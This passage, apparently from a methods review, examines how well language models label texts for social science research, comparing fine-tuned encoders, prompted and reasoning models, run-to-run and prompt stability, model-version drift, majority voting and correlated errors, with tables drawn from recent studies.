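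None of these studies varied how much text in a language a model was trained on while keeping the rest of its training the same. A lower score in Swahili than in English could come from scarce training data, a poor translation of the codebook, harder texts or less consistent human coders. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different amounts of Swahili and have them label the same Swahili texts. Several native speakers would also need to code those texts, because a model can't be expected to agree with them more than they agree with one another.

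## Architecture, instruction tuning and reasoning before answering

Models of the same size, trained on largely the same text, can still produce labels in different ways. Some choose from a fixed list of categories, while others write their answer one token at a time. Developers also train models further after pretraining, and many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can turn this reasoning on or off without changing models, so its effect is easier to isolate than that of size or training data.

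### Encoders and decoders

Chat models are decoders, which write text in response to a prompt. Encoders such as RoBERTa read the whole text at once and convert it into a list of numbers. To get labels from an encoder, a researcher adds a small output layer that scores each category, then fine-tunes the model on labelled examples until the right categories tend to score highest. The resulting classifier does only that task, but it always chooses from the given categories. It also gives the same output each time if the software and random seed are unchanged, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026).

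An encoder classifier learns what "protest" means from texts that past coders labeled, not from the codebook, so it picks up the coders' unwritten habits as well as their rules. A prompted decoder is given the written rules, but usually nothing that shows those habits.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, replaced the classifiers from 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial decision model that picks from a fixed set of answers. They gave Jev each paper's label definitions but no labelled examples. On 38 of the 46 test sets, the original paper's method had learned from that paper's labels, and Jev beat it or came within half a point on only four of them. On the other eight, where the original method had not learned from the labels, Jev beat it or came within half a point on all eight.

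Jev fell short on 34 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of these shortfalls mainly to conventions that aren't clear from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups. Jev followed the label's literal meaning and applied it to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. But adding sentences that stated such conventions raised scores by only 2.5 points on average. Either conventions explain less of the shortfall than the count suggests, or they are easier to learn from examples than from a sentence.

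### When a small fine-tuned model wins

Šuppa and Kopčan then allowed 500 labelled training examples per task. They fine-tuned encoders, which have only a few hundred million parameters, and separately ran a program that searched for better questions to ask Jev and fitted a simple regression to its answers. These are the scores on five of the tasks:

| Task | Jev, prompt only | Jev, improved questions | Encoder, 500 examples | Paper's method |
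|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events in news | 54.4 | 61.1 | 30.8 | 68.6 |
| Stance in social media posts | 60.7 | 77.0 | 69.8 | 81.2 |
| Implicit hate speech | 41.9 | 61.2 | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| Purpose of edits to scientific papers | 66.3 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 84.3 |
| What a text implies | 77.0 | 81.8 | 85.9 | 92.4 |

They summarise each method by how much of the gap it closes:

share closed = (new score − prompt-only score) / (paper's score − prompt-only score)

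On stance, the encoder scores 69.8, which closes 44% of the gap between 60.7 and 81.2. Across 13 tasks, the median share of the gap closed was 59% for the encoder and 72% for the improved questions. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, a much larger decoder, on the same examples closed 97%. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The labelled examples therefore seem to matter more than the encoder design, because a decoder trained on them did better than the encoder.

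A small fine-tuned encoder therefore usually beats a large prompted model when a project has several hundred consistent labels, though it can fail badly, as it did when the task was to order events. A project needs more than 500 labels in total, because each task used another 376 to 1,000 to choose among versions. Šuppa and Kopčan picked eight of the 13 tasks for their large gaps, but the five they added by a fixed rule gave nearly the same medians.

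Rare categories remain a problem even with far more data. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) fine-tuned ModernBERT, an encoder with 149 million parameters, on 170,623 terrorist incidents. On later incidents, it reached an F1 of 0.95 for bombings, against 0.96 for ConfliBERT, an encoder pretrained on text about conflict. Its overall accuracy was 75.5%, against ConfliBERT's 79.3%. Meher attributes this gap to hijackings and two other rare categories, but those make up under 2% of the test incidents, so missing them can't account for a difference of almost four points. The models must also differ on common incidents, perhaps by mislabeling some of them as rare ones.

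Fine-tuning also makes a model more likely to repeat past coding decisions. In Mishra and colleagues' audit, fine-tuned models matched the old labels more often, but they also kept those labels more often when the definitions changed.

### Instruction tuning and later training

Researchers can get labels from a base model, which has had no instruction tuning, by turning the task into a sentence with a blank, such as "This review is ___", and comparing the probabilities of "good" and "bad". Instruction tuning makes this unnecessary. Nearly all the models in recent annotation studies have had it, so its presence can't explain why some agree with people more than others. Some papers, however, use "base" to mean an instruction-tuned model with reasoning switched off.

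The type of later training varies. Cloudflare made its decision model, Clef, by training Qwen3.8-27B further to answer fixed-choice questions. When Šuppa and Kopčan gave both models the same improved questions and read Qwen's answers from its token probabilities, Qwen was a median of only 1.7 points behind Clef.

Training a model to reason can make a much larger difference, sometimes for the worse. *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) compared ordinary models with DeepSeek's reasoning versions of them. On five-way ratings of Amazon reviews, Llama 3.3 70B scored 82.5 and the DeepSeek version scored 64.1. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, DeepSeek-V3 scored 97.9 and its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, scored 78.0. Both DeepSeek models reached 99.3 when the prompt included labelled examples, so R1 could clearly recognise sentiment and had probably misjudged what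 the task required.

### Forty-six configurations on the same interviews

Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of reasoning that uses a real codebook, in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* They tested 20 models from six developers in 46 configurations, which differed in whether and how much the model reasoned. The texts were 150 invented interviews in which refugees describe their unmet needs, often indirectly and alongside other complaints. Coders picked the main need from nine categories, such as food, physical safety and discrimination.

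Two experienced people coded every interview independently and agreed with an alpha of 0.938. A lead researcher settled their eight disagreements. Each model configuration coded every interview seven times from the same codebook, and its most common answer was taken as its label. Of the 46 configurations, 32 had an alpha of at least 0.80 with the final human labels. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 0.922.

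Marston and colleagues slightly overstate the strong models' performance when they call them comparable to experienced coders. If the lead researcher sided with one of the two coders each time, the coders averaged four errors each against the final labels, while an alpha of 0.922 corresponds to about ten errors. Thirteen of the 14 models they examined closely had particular trouble with physical safety, and none was strong at recognising needs outside the named categories.

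Eight models ran with reasoning off and on. The two GPT models ran at several reasoning levels, and the table shows each model's best result.

| Model | Alpha, reasoning off | Alpha, reasoning on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.606 | 0.815 | 0.209 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.651 | 0.838 | 0.187 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.853 | 0.078 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.853 | 0.038 |
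| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.672 | 0.876 | 0.204 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.823 | 0.899 | 0.076 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0.135 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.664 | 0.899 | 0.235 |

Every model scored higher when it reasoned before answering, and the weakest improved most. Scores ranged from 0.606 to 0.823 without reasoning but only from 0.815 to 0.899 with it, so much of the gap between these models came from how well they answer without reasoning first.

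Reasoning before answering reduced different errors in different models. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a need that the interview didn't mention in 11.4% of its answers, and with reasoning it did so in 0.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely made that mistake in either mode. It improved mainly by choosing a secondary need over the main one about half as often, in 14.9% of its answers instead of 29.3%. Its unusable replies also fell from 7.3% to 0.5%.

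### Reasoning compared with size

OpenAI's models ran at several levels of effort, which allows a direct comparison with size:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.672 | 0.823 |
| Low | 0.691 | 0.807 | 0.786 | 0.899 |
| Medium | 0.807 | 0.876 | 0.815 | 0.868 |
| High | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.876 | 0.852 |
| Extra high | – | – | 0.852 | 0.844 |

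At low effort, the 120B model leads the 20B model by 0.116. Raising the smaller model's effort from low to high adds 0.154, and at high effort the two are level. GPT-5.4-mini catches up with GPT-5.4 in the same way. GPT-5.4 did best at low effort and fell from 0.899 to 0.844 with more reasoning, but that drop amounts to about seven interviews and could be chance.

Gemma 4 31B is a dense model, while Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model of the same generation that uses only about 4 billion of its parameters per token. The dense model was ahead by about nine interviews without reasoning, but behind by about four when both models reasoned before answering. Neither gap is large enough to show that one design labels better, but the results suggest that a model can label interviews well while using few parameters per token.

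Mistral's larger model scored lower than its smaller one, the reverse of the usual pattern. Mistral Large 3 had an alpha of 0.169, the lowest of any model, and the much smaller Ministral 3 14B had 0.302. The larger model chose the wrong category more often, picking needs that were absent from the interview 44.7% of the time, against 24.7% for the smaller one. It also gave a third of the interviews two or three different codes across the seven runs. Unusable output doesn't explain the gap, because it made up only 1.5% of the larger model's answers and 0.9% of the smaller one's. Marston and colleagues don't identify a cause. Their software may have passed the codebook to the larger model incorrectly, so the reversal is weak evidence about size.

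### How far to trust the gains

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the interviews and was also one of the models tested. It had no obvious advantage, since 16 other configurations had a higher alpha than its better configuration. However, text written by a language model may be easier for all the models to code than the speech of real refugees. Every interview was also in English.

Several of the researchers work for Kobo, whose survey platform includes AI-assisted coding, so the company benefits if models look reliable. They disclose this, and the people who made the reference labels did not help write the prompts. The conflict of interest is more of a concern for the headline claim about reliability than for the comparison of each model with itself.

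Choosing the best reasoning level on the same 150 interviews also inflates some gains. Averaging over all reasoning levels lowers GPT-5.4-mini's gain from 0.204 to 0.160 and GPT-5.4's from 0.076 to 0.043. The Claude and Gemma models in the table had only one reasoning level each, so their gains aren't inflated in this way.

A few statements in the paper don't match its appendix. The text puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning once in the "tentative" group and once in the "unreliable" group. At 0.651, it belongs in the "unreliable" group, and the totals for each group are correct. Marston and colleagues write that reasoning consistently added 10 to 15 points to their relevance score, which gives partial credit for choosing a secondary need. Five of the eight models gained roughly that much, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gained only two to four points.

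A model whose reasoning can be turned on or off may perform unusually poorly with it off. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found that Qwen3 models with reasoning off were less accurate on numerical questions than the older Qwen2.5 models, which have no reasoning mode. If the same is true of annotation, part of the gain from turning reasoning on only recovers accuracy that the model lost by being designed with both modes.

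### Where reasoning doesn't help

Huang and Wang also switched reasoning on and off in seven open-weight models, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. The average changes in F1, in points, were:

| Texts | Number of labels | Change without examples | Change at each mode's best number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Amazon reviews | 5 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Emotions in online comments | 27 | +4.3 | +3.4 |

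They conclude that reasoning helps when a task requires many fine distinctions. On easy reviews, they found that reasoning led models to give too much weight to a minor complaint and switch from the right answer to a wrong one. With only three datasets, however, the effect of the number of labels can't be separated from the effects of other differences between film reviews and emotional comments.

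In sarcasm detection, which has only two labels, the effect of reasoning before answering depends on the model. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) used tweets that their own writers had labeled as sarcastic or not. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's macro F1 from 32 to 53 but lowered Llama 3.1-8B's from 62 to 52. Among larger models, long reasoning raised Kimi-K2 from 56 to 69 and GPT-5.2 from 75 to 79, while Qwen3-Max fell from 62 to 61. More elaborate schemes, in which a model explores a tree of possible arguments, could sharply lower scores on simple tasks. One cut GPT-4o-mini's score on news topics from 83 to 48.

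Guo and colleagues also report that Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on irony when it answered directly. But its direct answers used about 40 times as many tokens as Kimi-K2's on the same tweets, so it was probably reasoning in both conditions.

The codebook may explain much of the difference between these results and the large gains on the refugee interviews. Marston and colleagues gave models definitions and rules for ranking competing needs. For example, someone refused medical care because of their identity should count under discrimination, not medical treatment. A model can work through such a rule in steps. The prompts for reviews and sarcasm listed little beyond the labels, so there were no rules to work through. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) fits this explanation, since reasoning models did better than others on every dataset when they had the guidelines,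 and their advantage was weaker without them. However, that comparison was between different models, and a firmer test would switch reasoning on and off in one model, with and without the codebook.

### One right answer or a range of opinion

All these scores count one label per text as correct. On contested texts, a researcher may also want to know how divided people are. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models what share of annotators would call a post hateful, find an emotion in a comment or prefer one chatbot answer to another. If p is the true share and q the model's estimate, the error is

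|p − q|

averaged over the texts. They compared ordinary instruction-tuned models of five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, with DeepSeek's reasoning models built on the same foundations. On texts that had split the annotators, with at least a third in the minority, the average errors across five datasets were:

| Model | Without examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, direct answer | 0.26 | 0.24 |
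| Ordinary model, asked to reason in steps | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Model trained to reason | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Asking an ordinary model to reason before answering usually helped, so writing out steps isn't harmful in itself. On these texts, models trained to reason beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of matched comparisons. Given no examples, however, they had a slightly lower average error than ordinary models answering directly.

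None of these averages is good. The true share on each of these texts lies between a third and two thirds, so answering "half" every time would give an error of at most 0.17. The models evidently overestimated how much people would agree. ModernBERT, fine-tuned on thousands of texts with several human labels each, had an average error of 0.16.

Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 gave different estimates. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3 took into account how people from different backgrounds might react. The researchers suspect that R1's tendency comes from training on mathematics and code, where each problem has one correct answer. The smaller reasoning models were trained to imitate R1's output, so they may have the same tendency.

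The same habit can raise agreement with a single reference label. A model that reasons first writes a chain of steps, z, and then chooses a label in light of it:

P(label | text) = Σ P(z | text) · P(label | text, z)

where the sum runs over all the chains it might have written. In any one run it writes only one. Once that chain has settled on a rule, the label is nearly certain, which is what a researcher wants if the codebook has a single right answer. But suppose six coders out of ten call a post hateful. A model that is certain the post is hateful matches the majority perfectly, yet as an estimate of how many coders would say so it is off by 0.4.

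Both effects appeared in Ni and colleagues' data. When they asked for the most likely human label instead of a percentage, the reasoning-trained models beat the ordinary ones in 62.5% of comparisons. Running a model ten times and counting its answers didn't recover the human split, and was almost always less accurate than asking for the percentage directly. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Comparing several different models may be a safer way to find contested texts, since the 13 that Nakamura and colleagues tested tended to disagree on the same texts as people did.

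## Consistency across runs, prompts and model versions

A model's agreement score usually comes from one version of the model, one wording of the prompt and one run through the texts. If any of these changes, some labels may change too, and what looks like a difference between two models may only be the luck of a particular run or phrase. Each source of variation needs its own test:

| What varies | What stays fixed | Test |
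|---|---|---|
| The run | Texts, prompt, settings, model version | Label the texts several times within a short period |
| The wording | Texts, settings, model version | Label the texts with several prompts that mean the same thing |
| The version | Texts, prompt, settings | Label the texts again months later, and compare the change with ordinary run-to-run variation |

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera call a result replicable if repeated runs of the same model on the same data reproduce it, and robust if it still holds after a reasonable change of model, version or prompt.

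### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical labels

Before a model turns its scores for possible tokens into probabilities, it divides them by the temperature, T:

P(token i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Suppose a model scores "populist" 0.1 higher than "neutral" on a borderline tweet, and no other reply is plausible. It answers "populist" about 52% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, so even at the lower temperature more than a quarter of runs give "neutral".

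At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score. This removes the random draw, but the scores can still vary. Computers round as they add, so a total can depend on the order of the numbers. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again, but 4 + 4 + 1,000 gives 1,010. Graphics processors split these sums among many units working in parallel, and the order may differ between runs.

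Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, list two further causes: speculative decoding, a shortcut that drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them, and the way some mixture-of-experts models route each token to a group of parameters.

These disturbances are tiny, so they rarely affect a clear case, but they can flip a label when two options have nearly equal scores. Reasoning mode probably makes such flips more likely, because one changed word early on can change the rest of the reasoning.

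### Repeated runs of the same prompt

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg's prompt stability score applies Krippendorff's alpha to a single model. For the within-prompt version, the model labels the same texts 30 times with the same prompt, and each run counts as a separate coder. Barrie and colleagues use a score of 0.8 as a rough benchmark.

At a temperature of 0.1, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave highly repeatable answers on most of twelve tasks, each with up to 500 texts. It was least consistent when guessing whether an American had voted for Biden or Trump from a short profile that left out party and ideology. Discarding replies in the wrong format did little to improve consistency, so the profiles probably contained too little information to determine the vote.

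Some models produce almost identical labels when they repeat a task. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), Llama labelled 1,000 texts twice, and the alpha between the two rounds was 0.99. The alpha between Llama and a GPT model was 0.80, but both models agreed notably less with crowd workers. The researchers suspect that noisy crowd labels explain this, but the two models could also be misreading the texts in the same way. In Vallejo Vera and Driggers' experiment with party names, Llama's labels were also nearly identical across runs, although they agreed only modestly with those of the human coders.

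### What a majority of seven runs buys

A common remedy for unstable labels is to label each text several times and keep the most common answer, as Marston and colleagues did with seven runs per interview. Suppose a model chooses between two labels and gives its usual one in 80% of runs. The usual label wins the vote if it appears at least four times out of seven:

P(4 or more) = 0.115 + 0.275 + 0.367 + 0.210 = 0.967

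The four terms are the chances that the usual label appears exactly four, five, six and seven times. For example, the chance of exactly four is 35 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2³, because there are 35 ways to choose which four runs give the usual label. Voting therefore raises the chance of getting the usual label from 80% to about 97%.

Voting also makes the labels much easier to reproduce. When a model chooses between two labels and gives a text the same one in 80% of runs, two single runs agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while two separate seven-run votes agree about 94% of the time.

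None of this depends on the usual label being correct. If it is wrong, a single run still gives the right answer 20% of the time, but the vote does so only 3% of the time. Over 100 texts of this kind, the expected number of correct labels is:

| Texts on which the usual label is right | Correct with one run | Correct with a vote of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 68 | 78 |
| 60 | 56 | 59 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
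| 40 | 44 | 41 |

Voting moves accuracy towards the share of texts on which the model's usual label is right. It improves the labels when that share is above half and makes them worse when it is below half, while also making them look more dependable. Reproducibility improves by the same amount in every row.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. At temperature 0 they are often almost identical, so voting has little variation to average out. Voting also cannot correct an error caused by the wording of the prompt, since all seven runs use the same wording.

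### Rewording the prompt

The between-prompt stability score measures how consistent a model's labels are when the prompt is reworded. A separate program, PEGASUS, paraphrases the researcher's prompt, while the instructions about the reply format stay the same. The model labels the same texts with each paraphrase, and each paraphrase counts as a coder in the calculation of alpha.

Barrie and colleagues generated ten paraphrases at each of 25 settings, from close rewordings to ones that could be garbled. A low alpha is more worrying among close rewordings, since a researcher could easily have chosen any of them. Among the loosest paraphrases it means little, because the question itself may have changed. On several tasks, including the tone of news articles and stances in political tweets, alpha fell below 0.8 or varied widely even at fairly mild settings.

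A low consistency score can come from formatting errors. When GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted survey answers about the country's most important issue, its labels were stable across runs but not across paraphrases of the prompt. Removing the replies that broke the format sharply improved the score, so the model had mostly been failing to return a usable code rather than classifying the answers differently.

The scores are harder to compare between tasks. Rating party manifestos from 1 to 10 was one of the most repeatable tasks, but for that scale Barrie and colleagues used a form of alpha that penalises near misses only lightly. Switching between 6 and 7 would lower the score only a little, whereas switching between "positive" and "neutral" would lower it as much as switching between "positive" and "negative". Alpha's sensitivity to rare labels also affects these comparisons.

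*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes a similar measure, inter-prompt reliability, based on how often pairs of equivalent prompts produce the same label. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) report in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that small design choices, such as prompt wording or model choice, shifted outcomes by 12 to 85 percentage points. That range covers both kinds of choice, so it doesn't show how much of the shift came from wording alone.

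Checking a prompt this way costs little. Barrie and colleagues collected 3.1 million labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo for about $158, and a random 2% of the data, costing about $3, was enough to recover the basic pattern on most datasets.

### Prompts that help one model and harm another

Paraphrases are meant to leave the task unchanged, but researchers also change prompts to get better labels. McLaren and colleagues tested three practices that guides often recommend on their six open-weight models: adding labelled examples, telling the model it is an expert political scientist, and asking it to reason step by step. They kept conditions identical across models and fixed the instructions before seeing results, so they couldn't tune a prompt to suit a particular model.

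Even with the plain prompt, a different model came first on each of the four tasks. Llama 3.1, one of the two weakest on average, was best at rating how far speakers in the EU Council approved of a proposal. Qwen3 led on whether climate change seemed near or distant, DeepSeek R1 on economic news and GPT-OSS on policy topics.

The recommended practices had opposite effects on different models:

| Practice | A model it helped | A model it harmed |
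|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | DeepSeek R1: average F1 up by about 0.05 | GPT-OSS: average F1 down by about 0.04 |
| Expert persona | GPT-OSS: a modest average gain | Llama 3.1: average F1 from about 0.40 to below 0.30 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Llama 3.1 on climate distance: 0.57 to 0.64 | DeepSeek R1 on economic news: 0.71 to 0.47 |

The same practice could also help a model on one task and not on others. Labelled examples raised DeepSeek R1's F1 on climate distance from 0.39 to 0.68, but its average across the four tasks rose by only 0.05. If the tasks count equally, the climate distance gain alone would have added about 0.07, so its combined score on the other three must have fallen slightly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-OSS on average but made it worse at rating approval.

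Some of the smaller changes may be noise, because the models ran at default temperatures and parts of the climate task had few texts. DeepSeek R1's drop on economic news is too large to be noise, because chance would seldom move a score on 420 texts by more than about seven points.

Llama's result with the expert persona is harder to interpret. Its F1 on climate distance fell from 0.57 to 0.23, although Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that the assigned role made little difference in their own tests. A drop that large could come from unusable replies, and the filter Barrie and colleagues used on survey answers would detect them.

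McLaren and colleagues conclude that interactions between choices matter more than the average effect of any one choice. This is convincing for prompting practices. Averaged over the six models, adding a persona or asking for reasoning barely changed F1, but particular combinations changed it by 0.2 or 0.3.

The conclusion is weaker for the choice of model. The best and worst models were more than 0.15 apart on average, and McLaren and colleagues describe model choice as the decision with the most impact. Their results show that the effect of size depends on the model family and the task. But they varied size only with the plain prompt and no examples, so the results don't show whether a small model reacts to a persona or to examples differently from a larger version of the same model.

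### Commercial models over several months

Fang and colleagues warn that developers can change a commercial model without telling users and can withdraw old versions. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that OpenAI updates models with "latest" in their names, such as GPT-5.5-chat-latest, without notice. Specifying an exact version avoids these unannounced changes, but only until the developer retires that version. Researchers who use an open-weight model can keep a copy of the model file.

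Detecting a change in a model requires a baseline for how much its labels vary between runs on the same day. If two same-day runs differ on 3% of texts and two runs three months apart differ on 8%, ordinary randomness is unlikely to account for the whole difference. If the same-day runs also differ on 8%, the later result is not evidence of an update.

In *Replication for Language Models*, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) repeated the same labelling tasks over several months with language models and crowd workers. The commercial models' results varied more from round to round than the crowd workers', enough to affect later statistical estimates. A Llama model installed on their own computer varied less than the crowd workers. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling therefore recommend open-weight models as the closest available option to exact replication. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe the study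 in detail.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept most of this but interpret the Llama result differently. If a local model is more consistent than people, the problem may lie with commercial services and not with language models in general. They also object that the comparison set several models against a single pool of crowd workers, which will naturally vary less. A fair test would use several pools of coders as well. Researchers might, for instance, hire three new research assistants each month, or compare assistants they had trained with others who had only the written instructions.

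The objection is sound for differences between models, since people from different pools may differ just as much. It applies less to the month-to-month results, because one commercial model followed over several months is reasonably comparable to one crowd platform followed over the same months. If the model varies more than the platform, adding other pools of people to the comparison won't change how much the model varies.

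Nakamura and colleagues came close to the design that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ask for, since they compared many models with both PhD students and crowd workers. The gap between those two groups suggests that the choice of human coders can matter at least as much as the choice among recent models. But Nakamura's study did not track people or models over time, so it can't show which drifts more.

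Once a developer has withdrawn a model, nobody can regenerate its labels. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) offers a way to break measurement error into parts, so researchers can judge whether results still hold after the model is gone.

### Reporting a distribution of scores

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera argue that researchers should stop expecting a replication to return identical labels. A single run produces one of a range of possible F1 scores, so they recommend running the task several times and reporting the average and spread. Under their proposal, a replication succeeds if its results fall within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the original average. They suggest similar margins for the share of texts whose label changes and for any regression coefficients.

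Gemma 4 produced F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 on a task about political advertising. The mean is 0.5132 and the standard deviation is about 0.0011, so the range within two standard deviations of the mean is roughly 0.511 to 0.515.

Fine-tuned encoders return the same labels every time under fixed conditions, so the variation in their scores comes from how researchers divide the labelled texts into training and test sets. RoBERTa can score 0.81 on one division and 0.90 on another. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore divide the texts into ten parts, test on each part after training on the other nine, and repeat the procedure ten times with new divisions. This gives 100 scores, and another researcher who follows the same steps should get nearly the same average and spread.

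This standard suits models that can't reproduce their output exactly, but the two-standard-deviation rule makes replication harder for steady models than for erratic ones, because the margin narrows as variation between runs falls. If someone reran Gemma 4 on different hardware and got 0.509, the replication would fail over a difference that no researcher would care about. A minimum margin, based on how large a difference would matter to the study, would avoid penalising steady models.

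Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread of scores reliably. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the estimate.

A model's F1 score can stay the same between runs even when its labels change. In its second run, a model could correct ten labels, introduce ten new errors of the same kind, and finish with the same score. The share of texts that change label should therefore be reported alongside the average score.

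### Size, consistency and agreement with people

The evidence that larger models are more consistent is thin. Barrie and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on party manifestos. DeepSeek's labels varied more between runs, and its score fell much faster as the paraphrases diverged from the original prompt. GPT-4o is presumably far larger, but the two models also come from different developers, and only DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model. McLaren and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were less affected by changes in prompt format.

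There are exceptions. GPT-3.5's ratings of Bojić and colleagues' sarcasm sentences were much more stable over three days than those of the more capable GPT-4, and Mistral Large 3's labels were unstable in Marston and colleagues' test. A proper test would compare several sizes of model from one family, using both stability scores on the same texts. Without such a test, researchers can't assume that a bigger model will be steadier.

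Inconsistency limits how often a model can agree with people, because a model that gives its usual label in 80% of runs can match a fixed human label in at most 80% of them. But consistency doesn't guarantee agreement, since Gemma 4's three scores were almost identical, at only about 0.51.

Consistency is therefore a poor basis for choosing between models, but it can help a researcher decide which texts to check. If a text's label changes between runs or when the prompt is reworded, the text may be borderline, as is often the case when models disagree. A person should read such a text before relying on a majority vote to label it.

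## Different errors at equal accuracy, and what they do to research findings

Two equally accurate models can disagree with each other even when each gives nearly the same labels on every run. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) compared repeated labels from five models and found that the models consistently agreed less with each other than each did with itself. If models make mistakes on different texts, the choice of model can change a study's findings.

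### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Suppose two models answer yes or no about 100 texts and each gets 80 right. If they get the same 20 wrong, they agree on every text. If no text fools both of them, they disagree on 40. If their errors are independent, so that one model's mistake on a text says nothing about the other's, they disagree on

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

of the texts. The accuracy score is 80% in all three cases.

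The overlap also determines how much a majority vote can gain. With three such models and independent errors, the vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

Other patterns of overlap give very different results:

| Errors of three models, each 80% accurate | Disagreement between any two | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| All on the same 20 texts | 0% | 80% |
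| Independent | 32% | 89.6% |
| Never two on the same text | 40% | 100% |
| Always exactly two on the same text | 20% | 70% |

In the last row, the vote does worse than any of its members.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions in 14 disciplines) and GPQA (448 expert-level science questions). Among models that scored above 60%, any two disagreed on 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of the GPQA questions. The study used fixed prompts and ran the models without random sampling, so little of this disagreement can be noise.

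The models still disagree less than they would if their errors were independent. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, and two models that each answer 70% correctly, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options, would disagree on about half the questions. The models therefore probably share many of their errors, though far from all. The range of disagreement should also narrow as scores rise, because two models that are both 90% accurate can disagree on at most 20% of questions.

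### Fourteen studies labelled by fifteen models

Most annotation tasks, unlike exams, have no answer key. Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu ran the largest comparison of models on political science labels in 2025. They re-annotated the texts of 14 published studies with 15 models, from 4 to 120 billion parameters, and collected more than 300 million labels. Yang (2025) announced the results in a series of posts, and the reading notes *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025)* give the main figures.

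Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 between the models and the studies' original labels, and from 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of models. Raw agreement was often high even when alpha was low, because many labels were rare. Models with at least 12 billion parameters were more reliable, and larger models agreed more with one another. On tasks where the models agreed more with one another, they also came closer to the original labels. These tended to be tasks where the text states the answer outright.

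*LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, a note from the same collection, reports that rerunning the original analyses with the models' labels changed the result's sign or whether it was statistically significant in 37% of cases. The standard deviation of the estimates was 1.9 times their mean, but this ratio is hard to interpret because even a small spread makes it large when the mean is close to zero. The 37% figure is more informative, and it is in line with the roughly one-in-three risk of a wrong conclusion for the best models in the replication project on 37 tasks.

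Yang and colleagues' alphas are clearly lower than those of Nakamura and colleagues, who used a similar selection of studies and found alphas between 0.29 and 0.64 with human coders for every model except Mistral 7B. Yang and colleagues' models were older on the whole, and some were very small. But age can't explain much of the gap, because in Nakamura and colleagues' study the Llama and Qwen models from 2024 did about as well as newer ones.

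The reference labels are a better explanation. Yang notes that some of the original labels came from supervised models (classifiers trained on hand-coded examples) rather than from people. When such a classifier mislabels a text and a language model labels it correctly, the comparison counts this as a disagreement. The original human coders may also have had training and unwritten habits that a prompt doesn't include, whereas Nakamura and colleagues gave people and models the same short codebook. Scoring the same 15 models separately against the human labels and the classifier labels would test this explanation.

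### Which models share their errors

Two models can agree because both have made the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly.

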